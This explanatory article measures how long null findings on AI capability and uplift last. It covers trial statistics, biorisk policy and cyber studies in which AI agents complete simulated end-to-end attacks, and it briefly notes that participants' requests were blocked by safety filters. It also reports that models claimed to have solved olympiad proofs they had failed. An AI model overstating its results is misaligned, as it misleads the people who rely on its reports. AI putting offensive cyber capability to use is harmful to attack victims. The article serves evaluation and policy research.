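# Measuring the lag between null capability findings and demonstrated capability

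## What is a null capability finding, and why measure how long it lasts?

A null capability finding is a study result that shows no detectable AI capability, or no detectable benefit to people from having access to AI. Researchers have reported such findings for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in fields that include mathematics, software, cybersecurity, medicine, persuasion and biology. Some of these findings have since been reversed by a clear demonstration of the capability or benefit that the earlier study did not detect, while others still stand. The time between a null finding and its reversal matters because companies and governments rely on null findings when they decide what precautions a model needs, and developers keep releasing newer models after those decisions.

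### Three results under one name

In the simplest case, a model attempts a task on its own and fails, for example by solving none of fifty programming problems. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). A failed performance does not establish that the competence is missing, since the testers may have written poor instructions or withheld a tool the model needed, such as a way to run its own code. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test scores as lower bounds, since an untried prompting technique could raise them.

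Other studies test people to measure uplift, which is how much better they do a task with AI than with the internet or other ordinary resources alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, describes uplift studies as ones in which participants attempt difficult tasks with and without AI assistance. A null in such a study means that the researchers could not distinguish the difference in results from chance.

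A trial can also support the much stronger conclusion that any benefit is small. Burton, writing for the health-evidence blog Evidently Cochrane, explains that when medical trials have included large numbers of patients and found no detectable difference, reviewers can say with confidence that any remaining effect is too small to matter and that nobody needs to run further studies. Many readers draw this conclusion whenever a headline reports that a study "found no effect", but AI trials seldom have enough participants to support it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

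### How a trial can miss a real benefit

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners repair a broken radio. They recruit 100 people and randomly choose 50 who may use both the chatbot and the internet. The other 50 may use only the internet. They are the control group, the participants who work without the AI being tested. Random assignment makes this a randomized controlled trial (RCT). It also means the two groups should be alike on average in skill, patience and everything else, so any difference in their results comes from either the chatbot or luck.

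Without a control group, researchers can't separate what a chatbot added from what people could have found anyway. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) criticize a 2023 study by Soice and colleagues for this. Students in that study used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. The study reported alarming results, but it had no comparison group that used only the internet.

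In the radio example, suppose 20 of the 50 chatbot users succeed (40%), compared with 15 of the 50 in the control group (30%). If the chatbot had no effect, luck would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about three times in ten. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant only when this frequency, called the p-value, is below 5%, so they would report "no significant difference".

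The confidence interval tells a reader more. It is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that captures the true effect in about 95 of every 100 trials. For the radio trial it is approximately

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/50 + 0.30 × 0.70/50) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.19,

or from 9 percentage points worse to 29 points better. The data fit a chatbot that does some harm. They fit just as well a chatbot that nearly doubles the success rate, from 30% to 59%. "No significant difference" is a correct description of this trial, and "no difference" is a claim that it cannot support.

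The problem is low statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the chatbot truly raises success from 30% to 40%, a trial with 50 people per group has a power of about 18%, so about 82 of every 100 such trials would end in a null even though the chatbot works. The researchers would need about 480 people per group for 90% power. With 5,000 per group, and success rates of 30.4% with the chatbot and 30.0% without it, the confidence interval would shrink to between 1.4 percentage points worse and 2.2 points better, and the researchers could say that any benefit is small. Real trials can fall between these cases. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study, had too little power to detect modest effects but probably rules out an average benefit above 2.6-fold.

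*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for novel claims about cause and effect. The stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but nulls more common, so the radio trial would need about 760 people per group to keep its 90% power.

Medical statisticians have complained for decades about misread null results. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a reported calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference its investigators considered worthwhile. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. Streptokinase, which dissolves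 blood clots after a heart attack, is a more consequential case. Only five of 24 trials of such treatments reached statistical significance, yet the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the individual null results for a long delay before doctors recognized the drug's value.

The evidence about streptokinase improved during that delay, but the drug itself did not. This precedent complicates measuring how long AI null findings last, because some reversals will come from a larger or better trial and would have happened even if AI had not improved.

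Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a small pilot, argues that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for these studies. It instead recommends describing in detail what happened, such as where volunteers got stuck and when the AI misled them about the equipment. Such descriptions seem a good way to learn why people fail, but they are less useful for determining when a null finding was reversed, because they give later studies no clear threshold to exceed.

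### Every study tests a snapshot

All of this would apply to a drug too, but with AI the treatment also keeps changing. In a model release, a developer makes a newly trained and tested model available under a name such as GPT-4 or Claude Opus 4. The next release may appear on the same website under the same brand, but it is a different model and often a more capable one. Researchers can only choose among the models that exist when they begin. They then need months to recruit participants, run the sessions, score the answers and publish, and by that time most users may have stopped using the model they tested.

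Paskov and colleagues describe an uplift study as a point-in-time estimate for one model, one population and one task. Updating the estimate is expensive because a new trial needs new participants, whereas researchers can cheaply rerun a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, when a new model comes out. One interviewee recalled how futile it was for reviewers to ask why the team had not also tried some other model, since doing so would have meant recruiting all over again.

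A null finding can become outdated even if the model itself stays the same. Developers alter safety filters and other settings after release, and a researcher preparing a cybersecurity study told the interviewers that a model had begun to refuse far more requests, though its name had not changed. Users change too. Another interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first, but thought the same person might succeed at the same question after six months of practice.

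How quickly a null finding goes out of date depends on the field, but software shows that it can happen fast. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts models' success rate on hour-long software tasks at under 5% in late 2023 and over 40% by the time of the report. A 2023 finding that models could not do those tasks would have been correct, but it would have misled any reader who took it as a forecast.

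### How much weight a null deserves

One side of the dispute holds that policy should follow measured evidence. Hardly anyone objects to this in general, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) finds the principle in directives from two US administrations that disagree sharply about regulation. The dispute begins when the measured evidence is a null finding, and it is sharpest in biology. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened and that informed people cannot agree on how much to worry.

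Peppin and colleagues made the most careful case for the evidence-first position in December 2024. They reviewed the public research on whether AI raises the risk of biological attack and concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk. For language models, they relied on three comparisons with the internet. Two, published in January 2024 by the research institute RAND and the company OpenAI, found no significant uplift. The third, from the AI company Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without full statistics. This evidence is thin, but they also made an argument that does not depend on the null results. Getting information is one early step of many in an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so a model could give much better answers without making an attack much more likely.

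The review states that it offers no conclusions about future models and that dismissing the risk outright would be irresponsible. It is best read as a statement about 2024, particularly now that *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) has reported that AI access raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

Another reason to take nulls seriously is that the tests are often easier than the dangerous task itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, though a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, answering questions about biology is easier than helping an amateur make a weapon, so a model that can't do the first probably can't do the second. This seems right if the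 testers got the model's best performance, but it applies only to the model they tested.

Critics of this reliance on nulls make two separate complaints. The first is that the studies were weak even for their own time. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, warned against treating the RAND and OpenAI results as conclusive. With many more participants, the same differences in score could have been statistically significant. OpenAI had also applied a correction that raised the bar for significance, a common precaution when researchers test several outcomes at once, since one may appear significant by chance. Without the correction, the results would have been significant, and other researchers disputed whether it was appropriate. RAND had not named the chatbots it tested, so it is unclear which models its null result applies to. A later RAND publication,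 *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, goes further and warns that flawed assessments may create a false sense of security.

The second complaint is that a null result on an old model is weak evidence about the next one, which would be true even if the study were perfect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the earlier uplift studies quickly became outdated as capabilities improved, but they don't specify how quickly. They call the resulting problem an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

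Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry more about waiting. They argue that demanding a very high standard of proof leads to systematic neglect of whatever is hard to measure or has not happened yet. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the tenth. They also criticise an article in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors call for strong evidence before governments adopt highly committal policies. Yet Casper and Bommasani both co-wrote the review by Peppin and colleagues, so people can agree on what the null findings showed in 2024 and still disagree about what to do with them.

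Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds no strong evidence in the existing tests that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but still considers Anthropic largely justified in having switched on stricter safeguards. On this view, a plausible risk can be enough to justify a precaution, even without proof.

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much inconvenience a precaution is worth, and partly about how long a null usually lasts, which is a factual question researchers can check. If nulls typically lasted ten years, a regulator could rely on a good one for most of a decade, but if they lasted six months, many would be obsolete by the time they were published.

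One hypothesis is that null findings in digital domains, where the whole task takes place on a computer, typically reverse within one to three years. A fair test must also count the null findings that have not reversed, because people tend to forget these and remember the famous reversals that make the hypothesis sound plausible. A bolder version applies the same lag to biological uplift, including hands-on laboratory work, and it could fail even if the digital pattern holds. A sound lag estimate would help developers and regulators decide how soon to repeat a test and how large to make safety buffers. Companies already express these buffers in computing power or months, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

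## When does the clock start, and when does it stop?

The clock can start when the developer released the tested model, when the researchers later finished their fieldwork (the sessions with participants, or the test runs), or when they then published. It can stop when a developer releases a model that can do the task, when someone tests that model, when the testers publish, or when somebody uses the capability in the real world, which may happen before any of the testing. With three starts and four stops, a single null finding can have twelve different lags.

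Two of the twelve are the most useful. Publication lag is the time from the publication of the null finding to the publication of the demonstration that reversed it. It tells a policymaker how long the null stood as the latest published evidence. Model lag is the time from the release of the best model tested in the null study to the release of the first model that succeeded. It comes closer to measuring technical progress. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

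publication lag = model lag + D − N

D is the time between the successful model's release and the publication of the demonstration, and N is the time between the tested model's release and the publication of the null finding. Because the formula subtracts N, the longer researchers take to publish a null finding, the less time it appears to hold.

An evaluation can appear long after the models it tests were released. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 AI evaluations and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the evaluation appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. Iacono picked the 40 for variety, so these figures may not hold for the whole literature. Suppose a journal article reports a null and a preprint reverses it, each with the median delay. The publication lag will then be 339 days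 shorter than the model lag. If the successful model came out less than 11 months after the failed one, the publication lag will be negative, meaning that the null will be published after the preprint that reverses it.

A study that tests old and new models together reports the failure and the success on the same day, so the publication lag is zero even if the model lag is not. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released results from a simulated company network with hardened defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Iacono dates GPT-5.6 to 9 July 2026, so the model lag was greater than zero but less than five months.

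### The less convenient dates

The end of testing would be a good time to start the clock, because it is roughly the last moment researchers could have switched to a newer model. But few researchers report it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of papers that evaluate language models and found that only 18.4% of those they could read in full stated when testing took place. For most of the rest, they had to assume it happened 180 days before publication.

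Real-world use is the stopping point that matters most to potential victims, but it is very hard to date. Attackers don't announce which model they used, investigators may find an attack months after it began, and nobody knows how the same attackers would have done without AI. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) notes that in autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. That is strong evidence that someone could use AI this way, but it does not show what a beginner with a chatbot could do, which is what most null findings in cybersecurity address.

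Model lag is imperfect too, because it tends to come out too long. At the start, the best model in a null study may not have been the best one available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap on an index of general capability compiled by Epoch AI, a research group. The median paper's model trailed the best public model at the time of testing by about 10 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet trails the later Claude Opus 4.5 by about 8. Such a paper might therefore be "reversed" without any progress, by testing a stronger model that already existed. They also warn that a result from a model far behind the frontier is not necessarily wrong, since a better model might have failed too.

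The clock stops at the first model that someone tested and reported as successful. An earlier model might have succeeded if anyone had tested it, so a model lag of six months is usually best read as "at most six months".

### When do two studies match?

Dates are of little use if the two studies measured different things. A later study should count as reversing an earlier null only if it uses the same task or a harder one, scores performance in the same way, involves the same kind of user, and finds an effect beyond the null's confidence interval.

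The last condition is stricter than it may look. In the radio-repair example from the previous section, the data are consistent with the chatbot doing anything from lowering success by 9 percentage points to raising it by 29. Suppose a much larger trial of the same chatbot then finds a clear gain of 15 points. It has detected a benefit that the small trial missed, but 15 points is within the original interval, so there is no reason to think that AI improved in the meantime. A gain of 50 points would be different because it is outside that interval, though the later estimate is uncertain too, so its own interval should ideally also lie above 29. Both results would end the null, but only the second should count when measuring how fast AI is improving.

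Tasks are easy to mismatch because hacking tests of very different difficulty share the name "capture-the-flag". Most of the studies below use these challenges, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable practice system and prove it by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. The challenges range from ones suitable for schoolchildren to ones that professionals fail. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) describes how an Anthropic employee entered Claude in a contest for middle school, high school and college students, starting by pasting the first challenge into the chat window. Claude finished in the top 3%. The contest took place in the period of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that RAND later included in a trial where people mostly failed. The two results are compatible because both the challenges and the people differed.

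The choice of measure matters almost as much. A study can count completed attacks, completed stages of an attack, or minutes per stage, and AI may show a benefit on one of these measures but not on another. If nobody finishes a challenge with or without AI, counting completions will show no benefit even if the AI users got much further.

A novice with a chatbot, an expert with a chatbot and an AI agent working alone are three different kinds of user. An agent here is a model connected to software that lets it issue commands, read the results and decide what to do next without waiting for a person. Differences between users cause the most trouble in cybersecurity, where researchers moved from testing assisted people to testing agents just as the models were improving.

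### Meta's null finding of 2024

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3 405B, then its largest language model, along with *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a report on the model's security risks. For the report, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. The main measure was how many phases of the attack they completed.

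With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase of either challenge. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

This was weak evidence of absence. Success varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects, according to the report. It also had no separate control group. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice from the first hour could have made the model look better than it was. Other features of the design could have made it look worse, such as volunteers running late for meetings in the second hour or not wanting to interrupt the model's long answers. A 22% gain among 31 novices could be luck, practice or a real benefit, and the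 study could not show which.

The same report contains another null result, which readers often merge with this one. Wan and colleagues let Llama 3 models act alone against a practice machine in 85 runs. The models could gather information about the target, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. The researchers had not tried more advanced prompting or agent software, and they acknowledged that a more determined user might do better. This second result is the closer comparison for any later test of an agent, because in both cases the model has no human player to help it.

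### RAND's trial and re-test

The UK AI Security Institute later commissioned a much better-designed study from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial with 157 participants, conducted between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, and they attempted three simulated end-to-end attacks. Half had access to AI models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1.

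Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant. AI helped most on the opening questions of each attack, so counting completed attacks probably understates its benefit. Safety filters blocked at least one request for half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups.

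An 18-point gain is not negligible, but the estimate is imprecise. If about half the participants were novices, each group would have had roughly 39 of them, and the 95% confidence interval would extend about 22 points on either side. The true gain for novices could then be anything from slightly below zero to about 40 points. A later study would have to find a gain of more than about 40 points to show that AI's benefit on the easiest attack had increased. On the harder attacks, the trial is much less likely to have missed a benefit, at least on completion, because almost everyone with AI failed.

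RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and a re-test, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), on 25 June. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when processes stopped responding.

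In at least one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target system, which saved it time and money. That run was not an independent solution, which slightly weakens the result. There were also no defenders trying to detect or stop the attacks, but this was true in both studies.

Claude Opus 4.1 came out on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 (Epoch AI, *Claude Opus 4.6*), and Sonnet 4.6 followed later that month. Sperisen and colleagues describe their results as capabilities "as of April 2026", which is the best available date for the re-test. This table gives the lag from each start date to each stop date, with negative values where the stop date came first.

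| Clock starts at | Release of Opus 4.6 (5 Feb 2026) | Re-test (about April 2026) | Publication of re-test (25 June 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release of GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025) | 182 days | about 8 months | 322 days |
| End of fieldwork (Jan 2026) | 1 to 5 weeks | about 3 months | 5 to 6 months |
| Publication of trial (28 May 2026) | −112 days | −1 to −2 months | 28 days |

The publication lag is 28 days and the model lag is 182 days, or about six months. They differ because the trial appeared 294 days after GPT-5's release, while the re-test appeared 140 days after Opus 4.6's (182 + 140 − 294 = 28). If RAND had published the trial five weeks later, the publication lag would have been negative, with the same models and results.

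The 28-day figure is probably the least informative number in the table. RAND held both sets of results and decided when to release them, so the gap mostly reflects its publishing schedule. The bottom-left cell is more useful to a policymaker because it shows that a model that could solve the trial's challenges had been on public sale for 112 days when the trial was published. The newest model in the trial was 294 days old at publication, slightly above the median of 281 days in Iacono's audit. If the clock stopped at first real-world use, and the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 counted, the null result would have been out of date while participants were still taking part.

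The lags are much longer when measured from Meta's null. Wan and colleagues dated their report 23 July 2024, the day Meta released the model, so N is zero. RAND's re-test came 702 days (23 months) after that date, or nearly 23 months after the report appeared on a preprint server in August 2024. The model lag from Llama 3 405B to Opus 4.6 is 562 days, or about 18 months.

These two figures are much less secure than the ones for RAND's own pair, because the challenges were different, Meta counted phases where RAND counted solutions, and an agent had replaced the volunteers. The lag would also be much shorter if the matching conditions were relaxed a little further. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports on a 2025 contest in which four AI teams each solved 19 of 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. If that contest counts as the reversal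 of Meta's null, the publication lag is about a year or less. But if a reversal must involve a person using a chatbot, there is none, because the nearest follow-up to Meta's human study is RAND's trial, which tested models about a year newer and produced another mostly null result. Meta's finding is then a censored case, meaning that its lag is known only to exceed a certain length.

### Did the re-test reverse the trial?

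The trial measured uplift, but the re-test could not because it had no human participants or control group. Of the matching conditions above, the re-test meets the one for the task but not the one for the user.

There is still a good argument for calling it a reversal. If an agent can complete the whole attack after a simple request, a novice who can make that request should succeed about as often as the agent. Sperisen and colleagues reason this way when they say that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. Nearly everyone had failed the harder attacks, so even a novice who caused the agent to fail half the time would show a very large gain.

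But this is an inference about novices, and people can use a good tool badly. The best evidence on this comes from *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), a study of a 24-hour university contest with 17 newly written challenges. Participants could use an assistant built on three Claude models, and the researchers ran agents on the same challenges with the same models. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. Many participants just pasted in the challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. Some of the weakest then repeated the request in the hope of a better answer, which worked only 13% of the time. Tang and colleagues concluded that participants' prompting often held them back more than the models' reasoning did.

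Their results also bear on the six-month model lag. RAND's participants had used one of the three models, Claude Opus 4.1. Running as an agent, it scored 4,300 points and would have placed fifth. SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges* reports that in a study in mid-to-late 2025, agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved nine of ten challenges modelled on real incidents. Two of those three models were also in RAND's trial. Perhaps a model from August 2025 could have solved RAND's challenges if someone had run it as an agent. In that case, the true model lag would be zero, and the change between the trial and the re-test would be in how people used AI.

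This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models clearly matter too. In the university contest, the best agent's score fell from 4,900 to 1,100 when Tang and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.5 with the older and smaller Haiku 3.5. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tests only agents, on one simulated 32-step attack, so the task, the measure and the user stay the same. With a fixed computing budget, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This large improvement happened over about the same 18 months that separate Llama 3 405B from Opus 4.6. It is consistent with AISI's February 2026 estimate, reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months.

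These studies don't show how much of the difference between RAND's two results came from the newer models and how much came from the switch to an agent. Running Opus 4.1 in Claude Code on the same challenges would largely settle this. If it solved them all, the model lag would be zero. If it failed, the lag would be 182 days, or 109 if Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, could have solved them.

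Learning whether novices benefit from AI would take a separate experiment, because teams in competitions choose for themselves whether to use it. In a November 2025 contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that the teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. Stronger teams may have been more likely to use an agent, which could explain much of the overall gap. IT Brief also reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams that used AI, which is a reason to doubt that novices will do as well as the agent alone.

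A better design randomly assigns people to an older or a newer model on one fixed task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes such a pilot, though the task was speeding up a machine-learning program rather than hacking. Participants had eight hours of active work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight. A cybersecurity version could give some novices a 2025 chatbot, some a 2026 agent and some neither, and would directly measure what Sperisen and colleagues inferred.

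RAND's re-test clearly shows that an AI agent can do these tasks. The finding about people has probably been reversed too, but no one has measured that yet. This is enough for many decisions. For example, a company deciding whether to patch its systems has no reason to care whether the attacker or the attacker's software did the work. But the distinction matters a great deal for estimating how long null findings last, because a six-month lag that includes a switch from chatbots to agents will recur only if researchers have another change of that size to make.

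### How to report a lag

Anyone who reports a lag should therefore give both the publication lag and the model lag, name the models at each end, and state any change in what the studies measured. For example, RAND's two studies have a publication lag of 28 days and a model lag of at most about six months, from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Opus 4.6. The null study tested people using chatbots, while the demonstration tested an agent working almost alone. If an agent's success on different challenges counts as reversing the null finding of Meta's human study, the publication lag is 23 months and the model lag is at most 18 months, from Llama 3 405B to Claude Opus 4.6. If it doesn't count, RAND's trial and re-test did not reverse that finding.

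## How long do models take to go from failing a test to passing it?

RAND's lag was hard to interpret because people attempted the challenges in one study and an agent did in the other. Lags are easier to interpret when a model works alone both times, because any real change in the score then comes from the model or the software around it.

Passing a test could mean scoring clearly above the null result, above half marks or close to the maximum, and models may reach those levels years apart. In each of the cases below, which involve olympiad proofs, planning puzzles and paid freelance projects, the lag depends heavily on which level counts as passing.

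### Olympiad proofs

By early 2025, leading models matched strong students in mathematics contests that ask only for a final number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could also write proofs. They gave the models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high-school students, within hours of their release, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. Each model attempted every problem four times. Two experienced olympiad competitors graded each proof out of seven points, so a perfect score across the six problems was 42.

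Petrov and colleagues posted their results on 27 March. The best of the six models they had graded by then, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 2.0 points, or just under 5%. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problems.

Models began to improve on this null result almost at once. When the researchers added Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released that same month, it averaged 10.3 points (25%), nearly all of them on the two easiest problems. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the contest for which the USAMO helps to select the American team. Two days later *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported the same score for a Google DeepMind model, whose proofs the IMO's own coordinators had graded. Willison (2025), in a blog post with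 the same title, noted that both models solved the first five problems and missed the sixth.

The publication lag is 114 days. The later problems were different, but they were of the same kind and at least as hard, and human experts graded both sets of proofs. The increase from 2 points to 35 is too large to be due to luck.

The model lag is less clear, because nobody outside the two companies could use either model in July. The best publicly available models scored slightly under 40% on the same IMO problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) provides the earliest good evidence for a public model. It describes MathArena, a platform that tests each new model on recent mathematics. In December 2025, MathArena submitted AI solutions to the official graders of the Putnam, an undergraduate proof contest. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, running inside software designed for writing proofs, scored 86%, which would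 have placed it among the top three human participants. Counting from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, the model lag is less than 11 months. At the next USAMO, in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95%.

The USAMO study's null result was arguably already wrong when it was published. Eight months earlier, at the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points, according to Luong and Lockhart. However, experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed two to three days of computing. Petrov and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models could prove olympiad theorems from the ordinary problem text, and for that narrower claim the publication lag is 114 days. For the broader claim that no AI can prove olympiad theorems, the lag is about minus eight months.

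The models' other weakness, not recognizing when they had failed, lasted longer. BrokenArXiv, a separate MathArena test, has models try to prove statements that researchers have altered to make them false. A model passes by refusing or by pointing out the error. GPT-5.4 passed only 38% of the time, despite scoring 95% on the USAMO, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed less than 5% of the time. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, reached 72%. The same researchers had noticed both weaknesses in the same proofs, but models took about four months to improve substantially on the first and about thirteen months on the second, which remains in part.

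### Planning puzzles

The planning case has a longer record because one group of researchers kept repeating the test. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in automated planning research, the player rearranges coloured blocks into specified stacks, moving one block at a time. A program can check whether any proposed sequence of moves works. *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* reported in June 2022 that GPT-3 solved three of 500 such problems, or 0.6%. The paper explicitly did not claim that no language model could ever do better.

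The test grew into a benchmark called PlanBench. The final version of *PlanBench* (2022) reports that GPT-4 scored 34.3% on 600 problems. The benchmark also has an obfuscated version, which replaces names such as "pick up" and "block" with misleading or meaningless words. The logic is identical, so a conventional planning program does equally well on both versions, but a model that relies on training text about stacking blocks will do worse on the obfuscated one.

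Newer models made uneven progress over two years. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) lists ten of them. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but none of the ten reached 5% on the obfuscated ones. The paper also tests OpenAI's o1-preview a week after its release. It was the first widely available reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the obfuscated ones.

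The null result lasted 27 months if measured from the 2022 paper to the 2024 paper, and 51 months if measured from GPT-3's release in June 2020 to o1-preview's in September 2024. The second figure is larger mainly because GPT-3 was already two years old when the researchers tested it. But Llama 3.1 405B also failed the obfuscated problems, and Meta released it on 23 July 2024, only 51 days before o1-preview. All three figures are correct, but the last is the most useful for estimating how long a new null result will last. The flat scores were misleading, because by August 2024 the obfuscated test had more than two years of near-zero results, with no sign that a model would pass it about a month later.

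The o1 papers also reported new null results. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 moves, o1-preview's score dropped to 23.6%. When the researchers made 100 problems impossible, it recognised only 27 of them and offered a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added a puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane. o1-preview scored 94% on it, or 52% after obfuscation.

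The null result on larger problems did not last long either. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks in eight kinds of puzzle, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they added in 2026, solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234 within its limit of 30 minutes per task. Gemini solved only 14 fewer tasks when they were obfuscated. In its written reasoning, it often recognised four of the puzzles from their structure alone, so training may have helped it there, but it solved just seven fewer tasks in total on the four that it never recognised.

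GPT-5, released 11 months after o1-preview, solved 21 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks (47%), a clear improvement on o1-preview's 23.6% but not a pass by most standards. Gemini 3 Pro, released three months later, solved 35. Corrêa and colleagues accept that conventional planners are still far cheaper to run and have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan, so part of the original null finding still holds.

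### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work than the two cases so far, which involve tidy problems with definite answers. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare what it produces with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

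When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1% and GPT-5 scored 1.7%, according to *Beyond the Hype*, a United Nations University article that presented the result as a reality check on claims about AI.

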